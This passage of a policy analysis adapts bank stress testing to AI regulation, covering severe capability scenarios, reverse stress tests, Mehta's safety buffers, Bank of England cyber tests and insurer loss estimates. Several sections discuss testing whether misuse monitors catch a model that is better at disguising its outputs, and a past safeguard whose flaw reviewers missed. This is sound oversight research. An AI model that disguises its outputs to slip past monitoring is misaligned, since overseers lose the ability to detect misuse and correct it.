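The Federal Reserve designed the 2026 scenario to fit the proposed guides before they were final. It contains 28 variables, each with a baseline path and a severe one. The main ones in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* are these:

| Variable | Baseline path | Severe path |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 4.5 percent at the start | Rises to 4.6 percent, then falls to 4.2 | Peaks at 10 percent in the third quarter of 2027 |
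| Stock prices | Rise 4 to 5 percent a year | Fall 58 percent by the third quarter of 2026 |
| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall 30 percent by the end of 2027 |
| Commercial property prices | Rise 4 to 5 percent a year | Fall 39 percent by the end of 2027 |
| Economic output | Growth rises to about 2 percent a year | Falls 4.6 percent by the second quarter of 2027 |
| VIX, 26 at the start | Stays between 22 and 26 | Peaks at 72 in the second quarter of 2026 |
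| Three-month Treasury rate, 3.7 percent at the start | Falls to about 3.1 percent | Falls to 0.1 percent |

The baseline path is close to the average of private forecasters' projections. Severity is the difference between the two columns, which is about five and a half percentage points for unemployment at its peak.

Once the staff had fixed the path of unemployment, they used an economic model to work out how far output, inflation and short-term interest rates would move with it. Where the guides left a range, the board mostly picked values about two-thirds of the way toward the severe end. For example, the VIX peaks at 72, about two-thirds of the way from 65 to 75. Speed also adds to the severity. Two-thirds of the fall in stock prices comes in the first quarter, which gives banks little time to adjust.

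### Why the test is harsher in good times

Stock prices had risen 16 percent during 2025, so the scenario has them falling by 58 percent instead of 50. The 10 percent level for unemployment follows the same reasoning. Unemployment rises by 6.5 points in the scenario if it starts at 3.5 percent, but typically by only 4 points if it starts at 7 percent.

The Federal Reserve aims to make its stress test stricter when the economy is strong, even though banks seem safest then. Lenders tend to make their worst loans in booms, when few borrowers default and house and office prices keep rising. Banks can also raise capital most easily then. In a slump, a stricter test would push banks to cut lending just when households and firms most need it, which would deepen the slump. The Federal Reserve tries to keep the test from amplifying booms and slumps in this way, an effect economists call procyclicality.

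The staff apply the principle even to late revisions. They publish a draft scenario in the autumn and update it in January with new data. If unemployment has risen in the meantime, they generally leave the peak at 10 percent, so the assumed rise is smaller and the weaker economy does not make the test harder.

Only half of this reasoning applies to AI. A regulator should not make the severe path milder after a slow year, because that is when developers can most easily build safeguards. But after a fast year, an AI regulator has less reason to be lenient than a bank regulator has in a slump, because tighter capital rules can make a recession worse, while better protection of model weights does not make AI progress more dangerous.

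### What one scenario leaves out

Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation as a Federal Reserve governor after the financial crisis, objects to relying on one severe scenario. A single scenario, however harsh, tests banks against only one combination of events. The invented bank from earlier lost 3 points of capital in a recession with falling interest rates, and its requirement came to 8 percent. Suppose it would lose 4.5 points in a milder recession in which rates stayed high. If it entered that recession with exactly 8 percent and paid its planned half point in dividends, it would end at 3 percent, well under the 4.5 percent minimum. Making the original recession a little worse would be a poor way to detect this weakness, because rates would still fall.

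Commenters on the 2019 policy had similar worries. One suggested testing banks against a war with North Korea or a collapse of the Bitcoin market. The Federal Reserve replied that it already added current risks to the basic recession, citing past examples such as oil price shocks and a sharp slowdown in China. These additions make the scenario richer but still leave banks with a single scenario.

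The obvious remedy is to run several scenarios and use the worst result. The 2026 reforms do this in one part of the test. 鲍 reports that banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. But when the worst result sets the requirement, adding a scenario can raise the requirement and never lower it. A regulator who goes from one scenario to ten makes the test stricter even if none of the ten is harsher than the original, and may need to make each one milder to keep overall severity the same. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would go further and have the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements. He considers the test increasingly hollow and wants the Fed to use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses.

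An AI regulator whose only scenario is steady general progress would miss at least two other risks. A model could suddenly improve at one dangerous ability while its general ability barely changed. Or the best models could stop improving while free, downloadable ones caught up, giving many more people access to existing abilities. Each of these risks should have its own scenario. The rest of this discussion covers general progress, which is the easiest of the three to put on a scale.

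### A scale for AI progress

AI has no data series like the unemployment rate, which covers decades and several recessions. The nearest substitute may be the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. Models soon solve nearly all the tasks in a single benchmark, after which it can't measure further progress, but an index can keep measuring it as long as someone adds harder tests.

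In November 2026 Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Later that month it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at roughly the same level. Epoch had calculated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A regulator who took the trend as the baseline path and double the trend as the severe one would get these figures:

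| | Gain in twelve months | Score in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline path | 14 points | 174 + 14 = 188 |
| Severe path, at double the pace | 28 points | 174 + 28 = 202 |

The severity of this scenario is 14 points, the difference between 202 and 188. Developers would have to be ready in one year for models expected in two years on the trend. A regulator would find the doubling harder to justify than to calculate, and could look for support in the measured trend, expert forecasts or the limits of present safeguards.

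### A high percentile of the measured trend

A regulator could measure how much annual progress varies and choose a gain that only one year in twenty would exceed, instead of doubling the trend. Suppose yearly gains are normally distributed, with a mean of 14 points and a standard deviation of 5. The 95th percentile is then 14 + 1.645 × 5, or about 22 points, which puts the severe path at 196. Anyone can repeat this calculation from public data, and a regulator who commits to it in advance can't be talked into a gentler scenario later.

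The standard deviation here is invented, and it would be hard to replace with a real one. The period from September 2024 to November 2026 contains only two full years that do not overlap, which is too few to estimate what happens one year in twenty. Fitting a straight line through the scores of many models could give a narrow margin of error for the slope, but that margin only describes how well the line fits past scores. It leaves out the possibility that the trend changes, which is mostly what a severe scenario is about.

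With the invented figures, a gain of 28 points is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, which has about a 1 in 400 chance under a bell curve. Yet METR, measuring progress in a different way, estimated that one leading developer had already doubled its pace. If a method rates a doubling as very unlikely in the same year that a careful evaluator reports something like one, the method is leaving out whatever caused it. The cause here was probably AI that helps with AI research, which had much less effect during most of the period used to calculate the trend.

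The index also lags, because it can include a model only after someone has tested it, and developers may be using stronger ones internally. A slow period would lower the trend too. If the best score gained only 5 points next year, doubling that would give a severe path of 10 points, less than the gain in an ordinary year now. To prevent this, the severe path could have a minimum, as with the Federal Reserve's 10 percent level. It would assume double the recent trend or a gain of 20 points, whichever is larger.

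### A high percentile of expert forecasts

Experts can consider developments that have not yet affected any score, such as a data center under construction or a new training method. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, asks a standing panel of experts about AI so readers can follow how their views change. A regulator could ask such a panel for a central guess and a range for the best index score in twelve months, then base the severe path on the upper end of that range.

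It would first have to decide what "the upper end" means when experts disagree. Imagine ten experts. Nine of them give a 5 percent chance that the index gains more than 24 points, and regard more than 30 as practically impossible. The tenth thinks AI research is about to automate itself and gives even odds of more than 30. There are two reasonable ways to combine them:

- Take each expert's own 95th percentile and use the median of the ten. The answer is 24 points, for a severe path of 198, and the tenth expert might as well have stayed at home.
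- Give each expert's forecast one-tenth of the weight and merge them into a single distribution. Half of the tenth expert's share lies above 30, which makes a 5 percent chance overall. The severe path is then 204, and it comes almost entirely from one person.

The merged forecast seems better for a stress scenario, because a regulator who asks about severe outcomes wants to hear from the person who foresees one. But it also lets anyone who wants a harsher scenario get one by recruiting a few more people like the tenth expert. Because the choice of panel affects the severity, the regulator should settle the panel's membership before asking the question.

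Most recent forecasts of this kind have also been too low. One bad miss, like the AI Futures Project's in August, proves little, since unlikely events do happen. But a regulator who uses a panel's 95th percentile should check how often outcomes have exceeded it. If outcomes exceeded it in four of the last ten rounds, the panel's 95th percentile is roughly a 60th, and the severe path should be higher.

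Many of the people who know most about next year's models work for the companies that would have to meet the requirement. Their forecasts are useful, but the regulator shouldn't let those forecasts determine how severe the scenario is.

### The ability at which present safeguards fail

In a reverse stress test, the regulator and the developer first work out what level of AI ability would defeat the current safeguards, and only then ask how soon a model could reach it. Suppose they conclude that the developer's monitoring would miss most attempts at misuse by models scoring 195. That score is 21 points away, which would take eighteen months on the trend and nine months at double the pace. Models reach 195 within the year only on the severe path, so the monitoring would need work under the stress scenario but not under the baseline.

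Finding the level at which each safeguard would fail shows whether a scenario's severity matters. If every safeguard would hold until 230, a severe path of 202 changes nothing, however alarming it may sound, and arguing over whether the figure should be 202 or 196 would waste time. If the monitoring would fail at 176, the problem is clear without a severe scenario. The developer also learns which safeguard would fail first, which neither a trend nor a forecast can show.

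However, it depends on people finding the weakness. If anyone had asked HAWK's designers how capable an attacker would have to be to break it, their answer would have been much too high. A developer asked the same question about its own monitoring also has an interest in giving a high answer, so outsiders should do at least some of the search for weaknesses.

A reverse stress test cannot set the severity alone either, because every safeguard fails at some level of ability. The regulator still needs the trend or the forecasts to judge whether that level is plausible within the period. It probably makes sense to look for the breaking points first, then use the trend and the forecasts to decide which of them the severe path should reach. A regulator that starts with the trend risks spending most of its effort on an estimate that makes no difference to whether any safeguard fails.

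### From index points to harm

A score on the index summarizes performance on tests, many of which have nothing to do with crime or weapons. It does not measure danger, although the analysis above treats it as if it did. Two models with the same score can differ widely in how much they could help someone break into computer networks, for instance if one developer trained its model heavily on security work.

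The Federal Reserve uses loan models, built on long records of actual loans, to estimate how unemployment would affect banks' losses. An AI regulator needs to make a similar estimate in two steps: first how well a model with a given index score would do a particular dangerous task, and then how much harm would follow from doing the task that well.

A common way to put models and tests on one scale shows how the first step could work. Each model has an ability *C*, each test has a difficulty *D*, and the model's chance of solving a task in the test is

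1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Take a hacking test with a difficulty of 174 and suppose that *s* is 0.1. A model that scores 174 solves half the tasks, a model at 188 solves about 80 percent, and a model at 202 about 94 percent.

Suppose that a real attack requires ten such tasks in a row, that one failure ends it, and that success on one task does not affect the next. The chance of completing the attack is then the chance of solving one task, raised to the tenth power.

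| Index score | Chance of solving one task | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 188 | 80 percent | 11 percent |
| 202 | 94 percent | More than half |

The index rises by the same 14 points each time, but the danger goes from negligible to serious and then to likely. With other invented figures, the danger might already be high at 174 or remain low at 202. Real attackers also retry, which would make every figure in the last column too low. Even steady progress on the index can bring a sudden change in risk, and a regulator who has only the index will not know where on it that change will occur.

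The second step, estimating the harm from a completed attack, is harder. An attack may disrupt a company with good backups for a weekend, while the same attack on a hospital could kill people. The regulator would have to consider who the likely victims are and how well they have prepared, and neither depends on the AI model. Bank regulators can check their models against the next recession, but the record of harm from AI is still short.

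### Whether severity without probabilities is arbitrary

A critic may reasonably ask why a regulator should make companies spend money on a scenario in which a score reaches 202 by next November if nobody can say whether the chance of that is one in five or one in five hundred. The Federal Reserve has faced a version of this objection. It considered choosing its scenario by probability, for example a recession that an economic model gives a 5 percent chance, but decided against it for three main reasons. People think about recessions by their severity, so they find it hard to choose between a 5 percent and a 1 percent outcome. The probabilities also depend on the model. Finally, a recession based on past ones is certain to have the intended severity, whereas a 5 percent outcome measured from an optimistic baseline might be quite mild.

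The first two reasons apply to AI at least as strongly. A regulator that announced it had chosen the 95th percentile would still have to explain why it had not chosen the 99th, and the bell curve above shows how misleading a precise probability can be. The third reason does not apply. A regulator can defend a scenario with ten percent unemployment without giving its probability because Americans have lived through that more than once, but nobody has lived through an AI equivalent.

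Good procedure can partly settle how severe a scenario should be. A regulator can publish its rule before it knows the result, apply it to every developer, and show what the rule would have produced in earlier years. The Federal Reserve did this with its guide for stock prices, which would have given an average fall of 55 percent from 2014 to 2025, against 52 percent in the scenarios actually used. Asking for public comment may also help, though less than one might hope. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* covered only five comments. Good procedure makes the choice of severity predictable and fair between companies, but the regulator can still choose an unreasonable level.

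Most decisions need only a rough idea of the probability. In the earlier example, an early start on weight protection cost $100 million and could prevent a $5 billion theft, so it was worth its cost if the chance of preventing one was above 2 percent. Suppose that on the severe path, where AI progresses at double the pace, thieves would have a 20 percent chance of taking the unprotected weights. The early start is then worth its cost if the chance of the severe path is above 10 percent, because 10 percent of 20 percent is 2 percent. Experts who put that chance at 15 percent and at 60 percent should therefore agree on starting early. If their estimates ran from 2 to 30 percent, the disagreement would matter, and the regulator would have to decide whether the chance was above 10 percent and defend that judgment.

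The same calculation is a reason not to use one severity for every safeguard. If the early start cost $10 million instead of $100 million, a 1 percent chance of the severe path would be enough to justify it. If it cost $1 billion, it would only break even if the doubling were certain. A regulator could therefore ask developers to prepare their cheapest safeguards for a score of 202 and their most expensive ones only for 188.

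## What is tested when the model does not exist

When the Federal Reserve tests a bank, it applies an invented recession to the bank's existing loans. It can look up who borrowed, how much they owe and what the bank could seize if they stopped paying. An AI regulator that assumes a model will reach an index score of 202 by next November has no such records, because nobody can evaluate a model before someone has trained it. The regulator has to test things that exist now and would matter if that model arrived.

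A scenario can test four things when the model does not exist: the developer's safeguards, its plans and how fast it can carry them out, the defenses of outside organizations such as banks and hospitals, and the money available to pay for harm. A developer could do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could have excellent monitoring but not know whom to call when it detects an attack.

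### Attacking safeguards with a substitute for the model

To test a safeguard against a future model, a regulator needs a substitute for the model. Suppose a developer uses monitoring software to spot misuse, and the severe path includes a model that is much better at disguising what it does. Skilled people who know how the monitor works could write the disguised outputs. Testers could also replace the monitor with an older, weaker one and see whether it catches today's model. This would imitate the gap in ability the developer may face next year. Professional intruders could test the protection of model weights by trying to steal them. The regulator might give the intruders an employee's password and several extra months, in place of the help real thieves would get from better models.

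Such a test gives the regulator a usable result, for instance that the monitor caught 83 of 100 disguised attacks when the rule requires 90. However, human testers can try only the attacks that occur to them. HAWK's reviewers were probably the best available substitute for a capable attacker, and they still missed its flaw. A safeguard that fails the test clearly needs work, but one that passes may just have faced the wrong testers, so the value of a pass depends on who they were, how long they spent and how much of the system they could see.

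### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, turns those three things into a number as part of a plan to adapt bank capital rules to AI. Macroprudential regulation aims to protect the financial system as a whole rather than one bank at a time. Mehta would start with the models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable and few rules cover them. He proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

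A developer's buffer under this plan would consist of safety work and restrictions instead of money. Three measures would determine its size. One is compute at risk, which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

*compute at risk = C × A × R*

*C* is the computing used to train the model, counted in arithmetic operations and adjusted for efficiency. *A* is the model's autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system the industry has built. *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, scaled so that the most widely used model scores 1.

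Mehta works through the example of an invented model that about 400 researchers use inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it can use many tools and work on long tasks but cannot deploy code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, which is more than 400 users alone would justify, because the model also writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's other products. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

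The company has disclosed only some of the tools the model can use, so Mehta gives each of the two scores a range and bases the buffer on the upper ends, 0.85 and 0.25. Compute at risk is then 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the company falls into it because it did not disclose all the tools.

Mehta's measure of testing is weighted red-team hours. A red team is a group of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

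*weighted hours = the sum, over all teams, of hours × independence × access*

| Team | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff, who can see everything inside the model | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor, who can retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute, which can only send it many queries | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
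| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires 1,000 weighted hours in the strictest tier, so the company is 412 short. Its own staff would need almost 1,400 more hours to make up the difference, while the institute would need only 412 if the company gave it full access. The formula therefore gives the company a good reason to grant outsiders that access.

The result depends heavily on the weights, which Mehta says are only illustrative. If the company's own staff scored 0.7 for independence instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,068 and the company would pass with no more testing. The formula also counts effort and ignores what the testers found, so a thousand hours would count the same whether they broke the safeguards every day or never. Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model may not be safer and uses a low number of hours as a sign of uncertainty.

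The remaining measure, the alignment robustness score, covers some of what the hours do not measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and rates how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when people try to trick it or conditions change. The invented model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it becomes less reliable on long tasks, although it resists single hostile prompts.

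All three results went against the company, so it has to cut most of the model's outgoing network connections and stop the model from writing to the pipeline until an independent auditor has reviewed it. The company cannot add users or tools, and it has to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier. Mehta expects companies to try to improve their scores without reducing the risk, and proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits in response.

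### A buffer for next year's model

Mehta designed these measures for existing models, and compute at risk is the only one a regulator could also apply to a future model, by using projected figures. If the company's next model needed twice as much computing and had the same autonomy and reach, the central estimate would be 6.3 × 10²⁵, which is in the strictest tier even with full disclosure. But the next model has no red-team hours or robustness score yet, so the most a regulator could require in advance is that the company recruit testers, agree on their access and leave time for 1,000 weighted hours of testing before anyone deploys the model.

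The proposal includes a trigger for sudden progress, the Capability Surge Index. It tracks how fast the combined compute at risk of the leading developers' best models has risen over the past few weeks or quarters. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models cross dangerous-capability thresholds announced beforehand, and how fast scores rise on tests of autonomous work. When the index rises, a government coordinator has to decide in public whether to tighten the buffers for the whole industry, much as bank regulators use the ratio of lending to national output when considering whether to require extra capital in a boom.

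The index can miss an industry-wide rise in autonomy because it measures autonomy and reach against the industry's leaders. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous within six months, the leading model would still score 1, the others would keep their scores, and compute at risk would not change. Mehta considers the moving scale an advantage because the standard keeps up with the industry, but the two faster signals would then have to detect a general rise in autonomy.

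The index is also backward-looking. That is good enough for restrictions a company can impose in an afternoon, such as cutting a model off from the network, and for most of the others in Mehta's example, but too late for weight protection that takes nine months. Mehta would relax the buffers when progress slows, arguing that rules that visibly loosen in quiet times are more likely to survive a change of government. He may be right about the politics, but for slow safeguards, relaxing the buffers has the same drawback as using a milder scenario after a slow year.

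### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta concedes several differences between banks and AI developers. One is that a bank's accounts must balance. The invented bank from earlier has $170 billion of loans and securities and $12 billion of capital, so it must owe $158 billion. If an auditor finds that $5 billion of the loans are worthless, the capital must be $7 billion. No accounting identity connects a model's abilities to its safeguards, so a developer could overlook or hide a dangerous ability and every other figure it reported would still look right.

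AI risk also has no market price. Every day, investors who doubt a bank sell its shares or charge it more to borrow, and these price changes may show a regulator that its test was too easy. Nobody trades the risk that a particular model will help someone attack a hospital. An AI company's value could even rise on news of a dangerous ability, because the same ability may be useful to paying customers.

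The most serious difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend to a bank whose buffer is too small, which gives everyone time to fix the problem. If thieves have copied a model's weights, no institution can make them secret again. The 2009 stress test could be strict partly because public money backed it, and an AI regulator would have to rely much more on what developers had done beforehand. The regulator would also have less time to think, since Mehta expects AI cycles to take weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years.

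Mehta acknowledges the objection that ratios and tiers might make AI regulation look rigorous without the conditions that make them work for banks, and so give false assurance. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the bank rules rather than their form, and that pilot exercises would show whether the measures are any good. This is a fair defense of a pilot but would be a poor defense of a binding rule, because 588 weighted hours looks as solid as a 9 percent capital ratio even though it has much less support.

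### Timing the response

Mehta's exercises would test a developer's plans and speed. In one, an insider tries to smuggle out a model the developer uses internally. In another, an attacker tampers with the software used to train models. In a third, several developers' models improve sharply at once. Observers would record how long participants take to assess the problem, how long the intruder stays in the system, how many of the recommended fixes they make and how well they report what happened.

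Exercises like these don't need a future model, because the organizers can announce what it has done. They tend to reveal ordinary failures that no test of a model would. For example, the only person with the authority to shut the model down may be on a plane, or the security team may learn of the problem four hours after the research team.

But an exercise of a day or two is a poor test of safeguards that take months to put in place. A developer may claim that it could protect its weights within nine months, and the regulator can check this only by having it do part of the work. The regulator could ask it to move one research group of fifty people onto the secure system and time the move. If that takes four months instead of the planned one, the nine-month estimate is probably wrong too, and so is every early-warning threshold based on it.

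Drills also leave out the cost of the decision. Staff will readily shut down a product that earns $50 million a day when they know it is an exercise, but they might wait for one more test in a real incident, when the evidence is uncertain and a competitor is about to release its own model.

### Testing banks against AI

A regulator can already test the defenses of outside organizations, and a more capable model would do much of its harm by getting through those defenses. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) describes how the most advanced models reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated cyberattack requires, while also helping defenders find flaws sooner. Financial regulators have gone furthest in testing such defenses, and the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, is now building AI into its tests.

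The Bank of England set out three possible futures in July 2026. According to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the outcome depends on how much further the models' hacking abilities improve, how quickly criminals get hold of them and how quickly firms speed up their repairs.

| | What happens | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers can use them | Constant strain from repairs, and dependence on a few AI companies |
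| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but smaller suppliers do not | One supplier's failure disrupts many firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve fast, criminals get them quickly and firms fall behind | A cyberattack that disrupts the whole system |

Even the best case involves much more repair work. The browser maker Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox bugs in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate, after AI made them easier to find. Hurried repairs can cause outages, so a bank could suffer serious disruption without anyone attacking it. The Bank of England thinks AI may change which scenarios count as "severe but plausible" by making faster and more widespread disruption more credible.

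The Bank confirmed in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that its next cyber and operational resilience stress test, in 2027, will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Firms and the wider sector will have to show how they would respond and restore services. In a separate exercise scheduled for December 2026, the authorities will practice coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 percent of the financial firms that responded expected AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

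The resilience test is exploratory and voluntary. In the 2024 round, the Bank asked firms to model a suspected attack on the settlement of transactions, and they supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The test is better at showing whether a firm understands its weak points than whether it could withstand an attack. The Bank has another program, CBEST, that tests security using intelligence about real attackers. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is also updating CBEST as attackers become more capable.

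Exploratory tests can still change policy. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* records that the 2022 round, about corrupted data in a retail payment system, led the Bank's Financial Policy Committee to revise how much disruption to payments it will tolerate. Firms also learned that a backup payment method is not enough, and that they may need to limit the harm in the meantime, for instance by giving credit to customers who are waiting for money.

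These exercises test financial firms, not AI developers. The Bank invites the firms that matter most to the financial system, and institutions outside its authority can join only as observers and advisers. A developer could therefore advise on what its next model might do, but nobody would examine its safeguards. If the 2027 test shows that AI-assisted attackers could stop payments for three days, the Bank can press banks to improve their backups. It has no comparable way to make a developer protect its model weights, even though it said in its July report that the speed of finding and fixing weaknesses depends partly on AI developers. The tests also leave out hospitals, water companies and most small businesses, many of which have weaker defenses than a large bank.

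The Bank is also discussing AI as a topic for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, in which it studies how banks, funds and other investors affect one another in a crisis. It had not decided by October 2026, and one person cited in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) said other topics were possible. Officials worry about cyberattacks, a collapse in AI share prices and AI trading programs that all sell at once.

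The Bank of England's current exercise, which covers private markets such as loans made outside the banking system, already includes AI. More than 40 firms must work out how they would respond if share prices fell 35 percent, inflation reached 7 percent and the British economy shrank by 4 percent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock*. Claims Journal reports that the scenario also includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a delay to AI development. Slow AI progress is therefore the severe case for investors, but a scenario for safeguards needs to assume fast progress, so a regulator could not simply borrow the Bank's figures.

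### Asking insurers to price a catastrophe

Estimating the damage from an AI catastrophe does not require the AI model to exist either. Insurers in the United States already estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government have them do the same for AI.

The existing program began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress required certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and in return the government promised to pay most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has also run an annual "data call" of insurers. Each year it now describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90 percent of them do.

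In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud-computing company with malicious software. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash, the types of building affected and the longest time the cloud service could be down (one week). Each insurer works out what it would owe for damaged buildings, interrupted business and disability claims, then divides the bill between itself and the government. For example, an insurer that faces $500 million in claims and has to pay the first $200 million plus 20 percent of the remaining $300 million would pay $260 million, and the government would pay the other $240 million.

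Insurers estimated that one hypothetical attack on nuclear power plants would cause more than $240 billion in losses. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

This method suits AI because the loss depends on what happens to the victims, whatever the cause. An insurer can estimate the cost of five days without card payments without knowing which model the attackers used or how it worked. Insurers have an incentive to get such figures right because their business depends on pricing policies. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a related theoretical paper, argues that the main obstacle to analyzing AI risk is that nobody has listed the possible catastrophes. People tend to infer future dangers from past ones, so someone has to invent scenarios before anyone can quantify them.

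Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, far beyond anything in the terrorism scenarios, but they still think the experiment is worthwhile. Many AI catastrophes would involve familiar damage, such as a disease outbreak or a failed power grid. People also considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Since the program is cheap, the government would lose little by trying it.

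They are less convincing when they say that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The Treasury asks what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. In the earlier inequality, *p* × *H* > *c*, the insurers would supply *H*, the harm, and leave *p*, the probability, as uncertain as before. A figure of $240 billion with no probability beside it could just as easily make people more afraid. The insurers' answers also would not identify which safeguard would have prevented the harm.

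### Whether a developer could pay

A regulator could compare the insurers' estimate with a developer's resources. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in cash and $1 billion of insurance. It could pay for a theft of its weights that did $5 billion of damage, but a $40 billion disaster would leave victims or taxpayers with $29 billion of the cost. This test most resembles the one for banks, because both sides of the comparison are in dollars. But a bank's capital can prevent its failure by absorbing losses, whereas a developer's money only compensates people after the harm. The money can't compensate someone who has died, and a court might decide that the developer owes nothing.

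Developers may have trouble buying the insurance. According to Econofact, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not get as much cover as it might need for lawsuits over emerging AI risks, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI systems. This is unfortunate because insurers who cover a risk have a reason to reduce it. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, who offer safety training and track how their customers drive.

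A developer's own reserves may also disappear when they are most needed. After a $40 billion disaster, customers would leave and investors would stop putting in money, so the $10 billion might be gone before the first court ruling. Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends for extreme AI risks, would avoid this problem because investors pay in advance. They earn a high return in ordinary years and lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. But the contract has to define the disaster beforehand, which is easier for a hurricane of a given strength than for harm done with a model that nobody has built.

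## How scenarios go out of date

A stress scenario can become stale, meaning that the world no longer matches its assumptions by the time a regulator applies it. A catastrophe bond written this year could have the same problem if it pays out only for a kind of attack that nobody uses by the time the bond matures.

A scenario can go out of date in its starting point, its assumptions about cause and effect, or the dangers it covers. For example, the severe path starts from an index score of 174 in November 2026 and reaches 202 a year later. Its starting point is out of date if the best model already scores 185 when developers first use the scenario. Its assumptions about cause and effect are out of date if it assumes a model scoring 188 would complete a certain attack 11 percent of the time, but newer models retry after every failure and succeed far more often. It misses a danger if it covers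 only cyberattacks and the actual harm comes from a biological weapon. There are documented cases of all three problems, and fixing one often doesn't help with the others.

### Scenarios that were old on publication

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) show how a scenario's starting point goes out of date. The office wrote five scenarios in a hurry for an international summit in November 2023 and warned that parts of them may "soon become dated". It did not publish them until April 2025, and it replaced them in June 2026.

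The office and more than 70 experts began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", important questions that nobody could answer with confidence. These were how capable AI would become, who would control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each question they described two extreme but plausible answers for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In one of these, "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected and investors move on. In another, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use.

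The office left British government action out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against each future. These are exploratory scenarios in the terms used here.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced the 2023 set, kept the method and nearly all the questions. It split the effect on jobs from the spread of AI, raising the number of uncertainties from five to six. It also moved limits on computing and data under capability and renamed several headings. The evidence was completely rewritten. According to the 2023 text, the best models had "limited capabilities in planning and reasoning, memory, and mathematics", while the 2026 text describes agents that carry out long tasks with little human help.

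The office also chose to describe outcomes by 2030 rather than particular models, because details about models could soon be out of date. In its fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That description will still make sense after the next ten releases, and it is precise enough for a ministry planning for unemployment, but a developer could not use it to check whether its monitoring would catch 90 of 100 disguised attacks. A scenario that sets requirements also needs figures, which will go out of date sooner than the rest of the scenario.

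Both sets of scenarios end in 2030. The first covered about seven years when the office wrote it, and the second covers about four. If a regulator keeps a fixed end date, its scenario will become less and less useful for safeguards with long lead times, even if every figure is still correct.

### How fast the starting point moves

To show how much had changed, the office cited the time horizons that METR measures. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, much like the one used earlier for hacking tests, but with difficulty measured by how long people need for a task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

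The best models' horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. It doubled roughly every three months on average.

The pace has held up since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

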